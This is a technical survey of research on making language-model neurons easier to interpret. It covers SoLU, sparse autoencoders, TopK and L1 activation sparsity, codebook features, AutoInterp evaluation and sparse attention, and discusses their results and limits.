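To test whether SoLU made neurons more interpretable, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU and ordinary models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each of the ten models, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking for a common theme in about 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens on which the neuron fired highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings.

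In models with up to 40 layers, raters marked about 35 per cent of the ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. With 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, or 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the smaller models is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was about 15 neurons and appeared at all four sizes.

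Nobody knows why the gain shrank in the largest model. Elhage and colleagues thought that its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater could miss in two minutes. If so, SoLU might still be helping, and a longer test would show it. They also considered that SoLU might have less effect on training in very deep models. That would be worse, because the models people most want to understand are large.

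Some of the improvement may also be due to the extra LayerNorm rather than to SoLU. The researchers trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function, and its neurons scored about halfway between those of the ordinary model and those of the SoLU model. The sample of 60 neurons is too small to make that estimate precise.

The raters also applied different standards. One found about 20 per cent of ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40 and 60 per cent. When the researchers discussed this after the test, the first rater seemed to have been stricter and less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU's benefit might therefore be larger by a stricter standard, although one rater's opinion is weak evidence for that.

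For models of up to about 12 billion parameters, the test is good evidence that SoLU with LayerNorm gives more neurons an obvious theme among their strongest activations, but it can't establish that the theme is right. The raters saw few examples of text that fitted a theme but left the neuron inactive, so a neuron that responded to only some mentions of apples could have passed as an apple neuron. A neuron with a simple but unfamiliar meaning could also have failed the test.

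### The neurons they found

While exploring the SoLU models more freely, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the one-layer model that fires on base64 text, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. This interpretation can be checked because, LayerNorm aside, a neuron in a one-layer model affects only the scores of the possible next tokens. Multiplying its output weights by the model's final matrix shows which scores it raises or lowers. This neuron raised the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words. Its effect matched the text that activated it, which is stronger evidence for the interpretation than either observation alone.

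In larger models, different layers had different kinds of neurons. Many early neurons put together words that the tokeniser had split, such as "Trend" followed by "ing". Three others responded to the token "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of them responded to the English word. A neuron in the middle layers fired on numbers only when they referred to a count of people. Conversely to the early neurons, some late neurons helped spell out a word token by token. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token in "stragglers".

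The clearest practical gain was in the earliest layers. Despite considerable effort, the researchers had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of any ordinary model, but they could quickly understand many of its neurons in SoLU models. They didn't systematically search ordinary models for the same neurons, so these examples illustrate what SoLU made easy to find without measuring how much it improved interpretability.

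"Softmax Linear Units" also reports that a neuron in a small model could seem to split into several in a larger one. A neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f) became separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. This makes it harder to carry a catalogue of neurons from one model to the next. Even a complete catalogue would not be enough, because someone would still have to explain how the neurons work together, and GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has millions of them.

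Elhage and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of MLP layers would help people edit the knowledge stored in them. They did not try to edit a SoLU model, so these experiments are evidence only about how easy the models are to interpret.

### What the small activations contained

If LayerNorm restores features that SoLU suppressed, unrelated text should activate a neuron more strongly after LayerNorm than before it. The table above shows how this could happen. Suppose the first neuron represents one feature by itself and also helps represent a second feature that is spread across neurons. Before LayerNorm, the neuron's activation is 3.79 for the first feature and 0.37 for the second, or about a tenth as much. After LayerNorm, the activations are 1.73 and 1, so the second feature produces more than half as much activation as the first.

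Elhage and colleagues looked for this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One author took around a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm, across a range of activation levels, and labelled each by whether it fitted that description. After the LayerNorm, the weaker activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of a single neuron, and the author knew which side each example came from. But the researchers found the effect striking enough to believe it was real, and they had formed the same impression from looking at various other neurons.

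The evidence for hidden features consists of a mathematical account of how they could get through SoLU, an informal check that agrees with it, and the recovery in performance. None of this shows how many hidden features the model has or how much they contribute to its performance. Elhage and colleagues suspected that many were essential to performance and even harder to study than the features of an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the activations before the LayerNorm could overlook these features and wrongly conclude that the layer was well understood. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many features they could not understand before.

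The possibility of hidden features also weakens the blinded test, because the raters saw only text that activated each neuron strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly 100 times on "left" or "right" and weakly 900 times on unrelated text. The 20 strongest examples would all contain "left" or "right", so the neuron would pass, even though nine in ten of its activations had another cause. A design that shrinks unrelated signals can therefore improve the test score by keeping them out of the examples that raters see.

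In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning at all levels. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make large activations monosemantic. They still thought that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly could reveal its main feature, but no longer considered them a good guide for choosing an architecture.

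The choice of text can also mislead. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron responds consistently to one concept in one dataset and to a different concept in another. The difficulty is not specific to SoLU. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that methods that explain a neuron in a single pass work poorly when the neuron responds to several concepts. Its method separates a neuron's activations into groups, explains each group, and revises the explanations by checking them against the activations. This uncovered meanings that the single-pass methods had missed.

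The share of neurons that count as interpretable can be much lower under a stricter standard. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 35 per cent for ordinary neurons in the SoLU test. GPT-2 is a different model, and the explanations had to account for how a neuron's activation varied, whereas the SoLU raters only had to find a common theme in its strongest examples.

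### Later uses and re-tests

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, trained a set of small SoLU and GeLU models. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used some of them to examine how SoLU affects the information inside a model. They joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another with a linear map, trained only the map, and measured the combined model's loss. If the early layers' output lacks information that the late layers rely on, no linear map can restore it.

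Brown and colleagues joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, using pairs of SoLU and GeLU models with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer where they tried joining the models, early SoLU layers followed by late GeLU layers gave a higher loss than the reverse. They suggested that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so GeLU representations may contain strictly more useful information. This would fit the idea that making neurons clearer has a drawback, even when it doesn't show in the complete model's loss.

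Another possible explanation is that late SoLU layers are more tolerant of unfamiliar input. When Brown and colleagues joined models to themselves as a control, SoLU models did better than GeLU models. They took this as a sign that SoLU models are easier to join for reasons of optimisation. Both mixed combinations did worse than a GeLU model joined to itself, so difficulties in training the map can't explain all of the loss. But that comparison doesn't show whether the difference between the two mixed combinations comes from the early layers or the late ones. Brown and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for much larger models.

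Foote and colleagues wrote a program to describe neurons automatically. They applied it to a six-layer SoLU model because they expected more of its neurons to represent a single feature. For each of the 18,432 neurons, the program took ten of the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, removed context that was not needed for the activation, and tried substitute words. It then built a graph of the tokens and contexts that activated the neuron. Processing the whole model took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

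They tested each graph by using it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten texts. However, they counted a neuron as firing only when its activation was above half of the highest value seen in the training data. Elhage and colleagues found unrelated text at weak activations, which would not count as firing under this rule. A graph could therefore predict every firing correctly and still leave out a neuron's other meanings.

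*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) also supports the idea that architecture affects how easy neurons are to explain, though it did not test SoLU. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation of a neuron, then scored the explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Their experiments included a sparse activation function, and they reported that training models with different activation functions improved the scores.

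SoLU's effect on performance, small in language models, has sometimes been larger in vision models. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU and LayerNorm to small image-recognition networks. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 per cent in designs based on MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but changed by only about 1 per cent in one based on ConvNeXt. The researchers concluded that the MobileNet designs depend heavily on interference between features.

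Hollard and colleagues also found that SoLU sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect, as in the MobileNetV3 design, where features overlapped more with SoLU than without it. Their setting differs considerably from the original one because they applied SoLU to each block's output just before adding it to the residual stream, not to the neurons of an MLP. Their results therefore do not contradict the performance figures for language models, but they show that the extra LayerNorm is not always enough to prevent a large loss of performance.

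None of these studies repeated the blinded comparison of SoLU and ordinary neurons, and SoLU did not become the standard for later language models. *GLUScope* (2026), a tool for examining neurons in more recent models, is designed for gated activation functions such as SwiGLU. A gated neuron multiplies two values, each of which can be positive or negative, and the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. Examples of strong positive activation, the kind the SoLU raters saw, would give an even less complete picture of such a neuron.

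### The turn to sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic looked for clean features in a model that had already been trained, rather than for a version of SoLU without the LayerNorm loophole. They did so because polysemantic neurons had given a lower cross-entropy loss even in models with one active neuron at a time.

"Towards Monosemanticity" examined a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and an ordinary ReLU. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. They studied most closely one with 4,096 features, or eight for every neuron.

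A SoLU layer with 512 neurons can give at most 512 features their own neuron, and any others must share neurons or be lost. No activation function can avoid this limit, but an autoencoder can, because it can have as many units as researchers are willing to train. The autoencoder also leaves the transformer unchanged, so the transformer keeps its performance.

The researchers considered more powerful algorithms for finding sparse features, but worried that these might recover information from the activations that the transformer itself could not use. A sparse autoencoder is similar in structure to an MLP layer, so what it can extract should be closer to what the model can extract. During training, some of the autoencoder's units stopped firing altogether, so the researchers periodically reset them to represent activations that it was reconstructing badly.

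Bricken and colleagues also required more of an explanation than the SoLU test did. They wanted to know when each feature was active, how it affected later computation, and how much of the layer's contribution to the model's performance the features together accounted for. The last requirement addresses the problem of hidden features, because anything the autoencoder misses should reduce performance when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. *Softmax Linear Units* had no comparable measure of how much its interpretable neurons left unexplained. Bricken and colleagues also examined text from the full range of a feature's activations.

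The approach leaves open whether a model is fundamentally made of these features or whether they are just a convenient description of it, and Bricken and colleagues took no position. *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the approach to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Barez and colleagues think SoLU's LayerNorm problem suggests that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, so that the features reappear in another form. They treat this as a reason to constrain the whole network during training, for example by requiring most of its weights to be zero.

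## Do neurons become clearer when only a few may fire at once?

SoLU left weak activations slightly above zero, so the LayerNorm that followed could scale them up again. Scaling has no effect on an activation that is exactly zero, so several groups have trained language models in which most activations are zero on any given token. Some penalise activations during training until most are zero, and others keep a fixed number of activations and set the rest to zero.

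### A penalty that networks can avoid

The simplest method adds an L1 penalty on activations to the training loss. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, minimise

prediction loss + λ × (average of |h| over all neurons, tokens and layers),

where h is a neuron's activation and λ is the strength of the penalty. Their neurons use ReLU.

As with a sparse autoencoder, rescaling can lower the L1 penalty without making any activation zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its activation. Doubling its outgoing weights then restores its original effect on the residual stream. If this is done to every neuron in a layer, activations of (2, 1, 0, 0) become (1, 0.5, 0, 0). Their sum falls from 3 to 1.5, but the same two neurons are active and the model makes the same predictions.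 Doing this ten times would cut the penalty to about a thousandth of its original value. A falling L1 penalty is therefore poor evidence of sparsity unless something stops the outgoing weights from growing.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training, provides some resistance. It works roughly like a charge on the square of each weight. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 and one incoming and one outgoing weight, both 1. A factor s multiplies the incoming weight and divides the outgoing one. With both penalties at strength 0.1, the total cost is

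0.1s + 0.05(s² + 1/s²),

which is lowest at about s = 0.82. The activation shrinks by 18 per cent and then stops, because the growing outgoing weight would cost more than the smaller activation saves. Cetin and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.1, so their models had a brake of this kind.

A stricter remedy is to fix the length of each unit's outgoing vector, as designers of sparse autoencoders usually do. Another is to penalise a quantity that does not depend on scale. Saphra and Lopez used the ratio of Euclidean length to L1 norm, which is 0.75 for both (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0, 0), so rescaling cannot improve it. They suggested adding such a measure to the training objective but did not test it.

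The loophole can appear wherever a penalised number feeds into a weight that is free to grow. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a memory that stores short runs of tokens as weighted sums of shared vectors, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. A learned matrix then multiplies each sum, so the model could halve every coefficient, double the matrix and get the same output. The training objective alone does not discourage this. A moderate penalty improved the model's scores on most tests, while one ten times as strong made all of them worse than no penalty. These scores do not measure how many coefficients reached zero.

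### TopK in the residual stream

TopK avoids the loophole because it fixes the number of active units, whatever their scale. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the vector each layer passes on, keeping the 64 largest of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries and setting the rest to zero. The "neurons" in this paper are therefore residual channels, not MLP units. Rotating the residual stream would change which 64 entries are largest, so individual channels matter here, unlike in a dense model.

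The last two layers stay dense because making them sparse too worsens the model's predictions too much. Takahashi and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. An eight-layer dense model had a perplexity of 14.67 on held-out text. With TopK in every layer, perplexity was 19.40, and leaving the last two layers dense reduced it to 16.13.

Takahashi and colleagues also introduced the constraint gradually. K stays at 64 throughout, but the entries outside the top 64 start at full strength and fade linearly to zero over the first 20 per cent of training. If K were 1, for example, the pair (1.0, 0.2) would become (1.0, 0.1) halfway through the fade. The researchers reasoned that standard training methods suit dense models, and found that the gradual change greatly improved convergence. One likely reason is that a blocked entry receives no training signal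 on that token, so if TopK applied in full from the first step, the random starting weights would largely determine which channels were trained.

One study measured how selective each channel is by adding up its activation on each token in the vocabulary and computing the entropy of the resulting distribution. A channel that responds equally to n tokens has an entropy of ln n. In the early layers of a 24-layer dense model, the average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5, which corresponds to more than 10,000 tokens. In the TopK layers, it was between 6 and 7, or roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens. The average rose sharply in the two layers without TopK, which suggests that the constraint lowered the entropy.

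A channel with low entropy can still have more than one meaning. One that fires only on "Paris" and "seven" has an entropy of 0.69, while one that fires on the names of all twelve months has an entropy of 2.48. Takahashi and colleagues also checked whether each channel's strongest tokens were related. They computed the similarity of every pair of these tokens, sorted the results into 1,000 bins and took the entropy of that distribution. This entropy fell from about 4.3 in the dense model to between 3.0 and 3.7 under TopK. But it is low whenever the similarities are all about the same, even if the tokens are all unrelated. The two measures are good evidence that channels became more selective, but weaker evidence that each acquired one meaning.

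TopK worsened performance considerably. In 24-layer models with 1,024 channels, it raised perplexity from 11.76 to 14.96, an increase of 0.24 in the loss. A TopK model with 2,048 channels reached a perplexity of 11.63, about the same as the 1,024-channel dense model. This wider model also had the most selective channels, so their selectivity was not just a symptom of a worse model.

In the 1,024-channel models, accuracy fell from 56 per cent in the dense model to 31 per cent in the sparse one on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 32 to 26 per cent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on either. Both models scored about 50 per cent on WinoGrande, which is what guessing would give on a test with two choices per question. Takahashi and colleagues describe the sparse models' accuracy on test tasks as largely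 on par with that of the dense models.

### Codes that are either on or off

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) also prevented models from encoding information in the strength of an activation. They inserted codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors called codes, after MLP layers or attention heads in pretrained models. For each token, the network finds the k codes closest in direction to the original activation vector and passes on only their sum. Each code is either included in the sum or left out, so it cannot carry extra information through weak activations, as SoLU neurons seemed to do.

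Scale is also a problem here because a code's length doesn't affect whether the network selects it. Codes could therefore grow and make training unstable. Tamkin and colleagues added a second loss that keeps the sum of the codes close to the vector it replaces.

The researchers first tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The MLP layers had only 128 neurons, but the researchers found codes for particular states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and the digit after it. They compared each state code with the best single neuron, with the neuron's threshold set so that both detected the same share of that state's occurrences. The expected state was present 97.1 per cent of the time when a code fired, and 70.5 per cent of the time when the neuron did. Swapping one state's codes for another's made the network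 predict as though it were in the other state, so the codes affected its behaviour.

Using only one code at a time made this network much worse at its task. Only 64 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the original network. Allowing 128 codes at once raised this to 96 per cent, but the precision figures come from the network that used one code.

Tamkin and colleagues allowed only eight codes after each attention head in a language model with 410 million parameters. This raised its loss from 2.41 to 2.74, slightly above the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes were on average over 30 per cent more precise than the best neurons at recognising patterns such as years beginning with 2. However, the researchers had first picked out codes that seemed to have a simple meaning and then written the patterns to match them, which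 gave the codes an advantage. Writing patterns to match the clearest neurons instead would show how large that advantage was.

### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with dense models. The researchers applied TopK to the MLP neurons, after a ReLU, and left the residual stream dense. They trained 35 models, each with five layers and 256 residual channels, on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models had 1 to 64 times as many neurons per layer as residual channels, and 8, 16, 32, 64 or any number of neurons could be active at once.

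The researchers concentrated on a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and 8 active at once, or about 1 in 1,000. An even wider model, also with 8 active, was less practical because nearly 23 per cent of its neurons almost never fired. Only 3.5 per cent of neurons in the chosen model were this inactive, partly because the researchers regularly gave inactive neurons new random weights.

To measure clarity they used AutoInterp, a test in which one language model tries to explain another's neurons. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, read the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a description of what they had in common. Using only this description, it then had to decide which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Ten did, and ten did not, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model:

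| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A score of 0.866 means the description gave the right answer for about 17 out of 20 passages, compared with 12 for the dense model of equal loss. Extra width seems to help a little by itself, but most of the gain appears only with TopK. All 35 models share one random seed, so the intervals don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

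Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small circuits by searching for the fewest MLP neurons that could preserve at least 95 per cent of a predicted word's probability when every other MLP neuron was fixed at zero. They found such circuits for 15 of 16 prompts, with a median of 12 neurons. For a sentence in which a hungry boy looks for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough. Some responded to words such as "for" and "something", one responded to hunger, and others raised the probability of "eat".

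These circuits are small partly because the architecture lets only 8 neurons fire in each of five layers, or at most 40 on any token. The circuits also leave out attention, which kept running in full. The researchers report no circuits from their dense models, so it is unknown how much TopK contributed.

Circuits in dense models can be fairly small too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 ordinary MLP neurons were enough to control how a model handled a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They also found that MLP neurons give about as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoder features do. Their figure of 100 is not directly comparable to Korznikov's 12, because their circuit covers a whole set of sentences, while each of Korznikov's covers a single prediction.

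*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) also supports limiting activity. Its models kept only the strongest units active during training, and they scored better on interpretability measures for circuits, sparse-autoencoder features and individual neurons, with a modest increase in perplexity. The L1 norm of their weights rose, which the researchers interpret as less weight sparsity, but it could also have risen because the weights were larger, with no change in the number of zeros. Either way, these results don't suggest that making activations sparse also makes weights sparse.

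### What AutoInterp can miss

Earlier research found that AutoInterp scores agree well with human judgements, but a neuron can score well even when its description misses most of its activations. This is because the test samples its ten active passages in proportion to activation strength. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times on passages about loud noises with strength 1, and 900 times on unrelated text with strength 0.05. The passages about loud noises would then make up 100/145, or 69 per cent, of the sample. If the neuron is described as responding to "loud noises" and the grader recognises all ten silent passages, the neuron scores 0.84, although nine in ten of its activations have nothing to do with noise.

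The researchers also displayed 20 random neurons at several levels of activity, which provides some evidence about weak activations. One neuron fires strongly on "good" and "great" and weakly on "fun" and "sure", which fits a single theme. Another fires strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising. It also fires weakly on "that" in a sentence about a tired prince and "it" in one about a telephone, though neither word introduces a surprise.

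Passages where a neuron doesn't fire are a weak test of its description if they are ordinary text, because a rare concept will seldom appear in them. For example, one of the displayed neurons fires on "listen" when a character did not listen. The description "the word listen" would fit every strong activation, and a grader would discover that it is too broad only if some of the ten passages without activations described a character who did listen.

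Using equal numbers of active and silent passages also makes the task much easier than predicting activity in real text. If a neuron fires on 1 token in 1,000, a description that is right about 90 per cent of both kinds would correctly predict 90 of the 100 activations in 100,000 tokens, but it would also predict 9,990 that never happened. A description can therefore score 0.9 even when more than 99 per cent of the activations it predicts in real text are false. This does not explain the gap between the sparse and dense models, which took the same test, but it limits what can be concluded about any one neuron from a high score.

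### Compressing the sparse neurons

Korznikov and colleagues used a layer of fairly clear neurons to study what happens when a network has to do the same work with fewer neurons. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the third layer of the sparse model, which has 8,192. For each dense neuron, they averaged the activity of every sparse neuron over the inputs that activated the dense one. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. Conversely, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the dense activity associated with a sparse neuron.

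The four sparse neurons most closely associated with one dense neuron had unrelated roles. They predicted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The figure of 150 is a count of neurons that tend to be active together. This is not quite a count of meanings, because a dense neuron that fires often will coincide with many sparse neurons that it doesn't represent. The weights provide separate evidence of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons, emphasizing those most associated with a given dense neuron, and compared the result with that dense neuron's weights. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations.

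They also found that sparse neurons that often fire together overlap more in the dense layer. This seems to conflict with the toy models of superposition, in which features that never appeared together were the most likely to overlap. But if two sparse neurons fire on mostly the same inputs, averaging the dense activity over those inputs will give similar results for both, whatever the weights are. The measurement therefore cannot settle whether neurons that fire together really overlap more.

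The dense layer had an eighth as many neurons as the sparse one and also lacked TopK. The experiment is consistent with the idea that a shortage of neurons causes mixing, but it does not isolate that cause. A copy with 8,192 neurons and no TopK would help isolate it. The dense language model with 8,192 neurons had a low AutoInterp score, which suggests that removing TopK could be enough to make neurons less clear.

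The sparse model also allowed a rare check of sparse autoencoders, because the researchers knew which vectors the layer adds together. They gave an autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. On average, the closest learned vector to each true one had a cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. Even with the correct numbers supplied, reconstructing activations did not reliably recover the vectors the model used, which is an argument for building sparsity into the model.

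### Why the theory can still be right

Bricken and colleagues argue that cross-entropy favours polysemantic neurons, no matter how few are active. Their argument assumes that there are fewer neurons than contexts. That shortage may be mild in the Sparse Transformer, because it has many neurons and is trained on very simple children's stories, which contain far fewer distinct situations than the web does.

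The 35 models offer a way to test this argument. If it is right, neurons should be much less clear in a model with 256 neurons per layer and 8 active than in one with 8,192 per layer and 8 active. Korznikov and colleagues trained both but give AutoInterp scores only for the wider one. Training equally wide models on more varied text would separate the effect of the data from the effect of width.

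Neurons with more than one meaning could also produce this score. If the grader recognised every silent passage, an average of 0.866 would mean that it recognised about 7.3 of the 10 active ones. The descriptions could then miss more than a quarter of the sampled activations, and every neuron could have a second, less common meaning. The result is therefore compatible with Bricken and colleagues' conclusion, which ruled out only complete monosemanticity.

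### Sparsity for the sake of speed

Engineers also want sparse activations because a chip can skip any multiplication by zero. Cetin and colleagues cite earlier findings that ReLU language models become sparse without any penalty, and later methods, such as TurboSparse (2024) and ProSparse (2025), that make them sparser. In their model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer before they added a penalty. With the L1 penalty they recommend, it activated fewer than 30, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent. With software written to take advantage of sparsity, a sparse model with 2 billion parameters processed text about 20 per cent faster than its dense counterpart.

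These models are nearly as sparse as the Sparse Transformer, with about 0.5 per cent of neurons active instead of 0.1 per cent, but their neurons may not be as clear, because each layer has fewer of them and must process web text. The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens. Even with the strongest penalty, which left less than one neuron active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred.

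Cetin and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in how many neurons fired. Fragments of web addresses and words such as "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, activated few neurons. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a passage. This pattern helps show where the model uses more computation, but not what any particular neuron represents.

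The dense models in the AutoInterp comparison measure this more directly, because they also use ReLU and have no limit on activity. Their scores of 0.565 to 0.667 suggest that ReLU alone does little to make neurons clear, at least in small models trained on children's stories. An L1-trained model falls between these and the TopK model in how strictly it limits activity. Running the same test at several penalty strengths would show whether its neurons become clearer as fewer fire.

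## What do sparse attention and mixtures of experts contribute?

Limiting how many neurons are active simplifies what happens at each token, but not how information moves between tokens. With softmax attention, each token's vector can depend a little on all the text before it. Barez and colleagues describe these diffuse patterns as difficult to interpret and audit. Researchers have tried replacing softmax with functions that can return exact zeros and adding learned gates that remove connections.

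### Attention weights that reach zero

Martins and Astudillo introduced the best-known replacement, sparsemax, in 2016. Given a list of scores z, it returns the closest list of weights p that has no negative entries and sums to one:

sparsemax(z) = the p that minimises ‖p − z‖².

One finds p by subtracting the same number τ from every score and replacing negative results with zero, choosing τ so that the weights sum to one. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2. If all three tokens kept some weight, τ would be (2.7 − 1)/3, or about 0.57, and the third weight would be negative. If only the first two keep weight, τ is (2.5 − 1)/2 = 0.75, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Softmax would give the third token 0.15.

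The number of nonzero weights in sparsemax depends on the scores, whereas TopK fixes it. If the three scores were a quarter as large, all three tokens would get nonzero weight.

Two later functions make the degree of sparsity adjustable. Entmax has a parameter α, and is equivalent to softmax when α is 1 and sparsemax when α is 2. Sparsegen has a parameter λ, and its simplest form divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax.

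| Function | Score 1.5 | Score 1.0 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Why sparse attention can point to the wrong words

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model that attends to only a few words bases its decision on those words. It used small text classifiers, two for sentiment and one for topic. In each classifier, an encoder, either an LSTM or a two-layer transformer, turned the words into internal vectors, one per word. Attention then selected among these vectors rather than the words themselves.

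The distinction matters because the encoder has already combined information from different words. In "not a good film", the vector at "film" might contain the negative judgement. Sparse attention could put all its weight on that vector and highlight "film", even though deleting "not" would reverse the classification.

Meister and colleagues estimated the importance of each word and each vector from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change. On IMDb film reviews, replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the LSTM's correlation between attention and vector importance from 0.77 to 0.98. The correlation with word importance fell from 0.36 to 0.31 in the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.44 in the transformer. On these reviews, sparse attention therefore identified the important vectors more accurately, but not the important words. On another sentiment dataset, however, the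 LSTM's correlation with word importance rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

They also measured how many words influenced each internal vector, using an entropy scaled so that 0 means one word and 1 means all words equally. The LSTM's entropy on IMDb was about 0.7 with either function. For a 100-word review, that is equivalent to about 25 words having equal influence.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may push encoders to mix words even more. Their entropy figures give this little support, because the entropy score fell slightly with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. They also state that importance became more spread out across the input words as sparsity increased, but the correlations they report are negative, which would normally mean the opposite. The sounder conclusion is that sparse attention does not undo the mixing that has already happened. Meister and colleagues acknowledge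 one contrary result, by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made their own explanation method more useful.

### Removing connections from a trained model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in every layer of language models that were already trained. They put a gate on each connection between two tokens. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open is

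sigmoid(q · k),

where q is the query of the token that reads and k is the key of the token it reads from. If the dot products for three tokens are 2, 0 and −4, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.50 and 0.02, so the expected number of open gates is 1.40. An open gate leaves the softmax weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero.

Further training minimises the expected number of open gates across all layers while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target. The procedure automatically gives more weight to closing gates when the loss is below the target and more weight to prediction when it is above.

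A head can also close all its gates and read nothing, which neither softmax nor TopK attention allows. With softmax, a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. This difference may explain why the later layers of the original GPT-2 put much of their attention on the first token, while the sparse version put almost none there from the sixth layer onward.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo, with 7 billion:

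| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. According to the abstract, they kept their original loss, but the targets were slightly higher. For OLMo, the increase corresponds to about 4 per cent higher perplexity. On a 64-token text, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, so 0.22 per cent is fewer than five.

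Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits by comparing pairs of prompts that differed in one detail and had different correct answers. They ranked each head by how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed when they replaced the head's activation with the one from the other prompt. They then counted how many of the top heads they had to keep to preserve 90 per cent of that preference. On a task that required GPT-2 to copy a letter from earlier in the text, they had to keep 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all the tasks, sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

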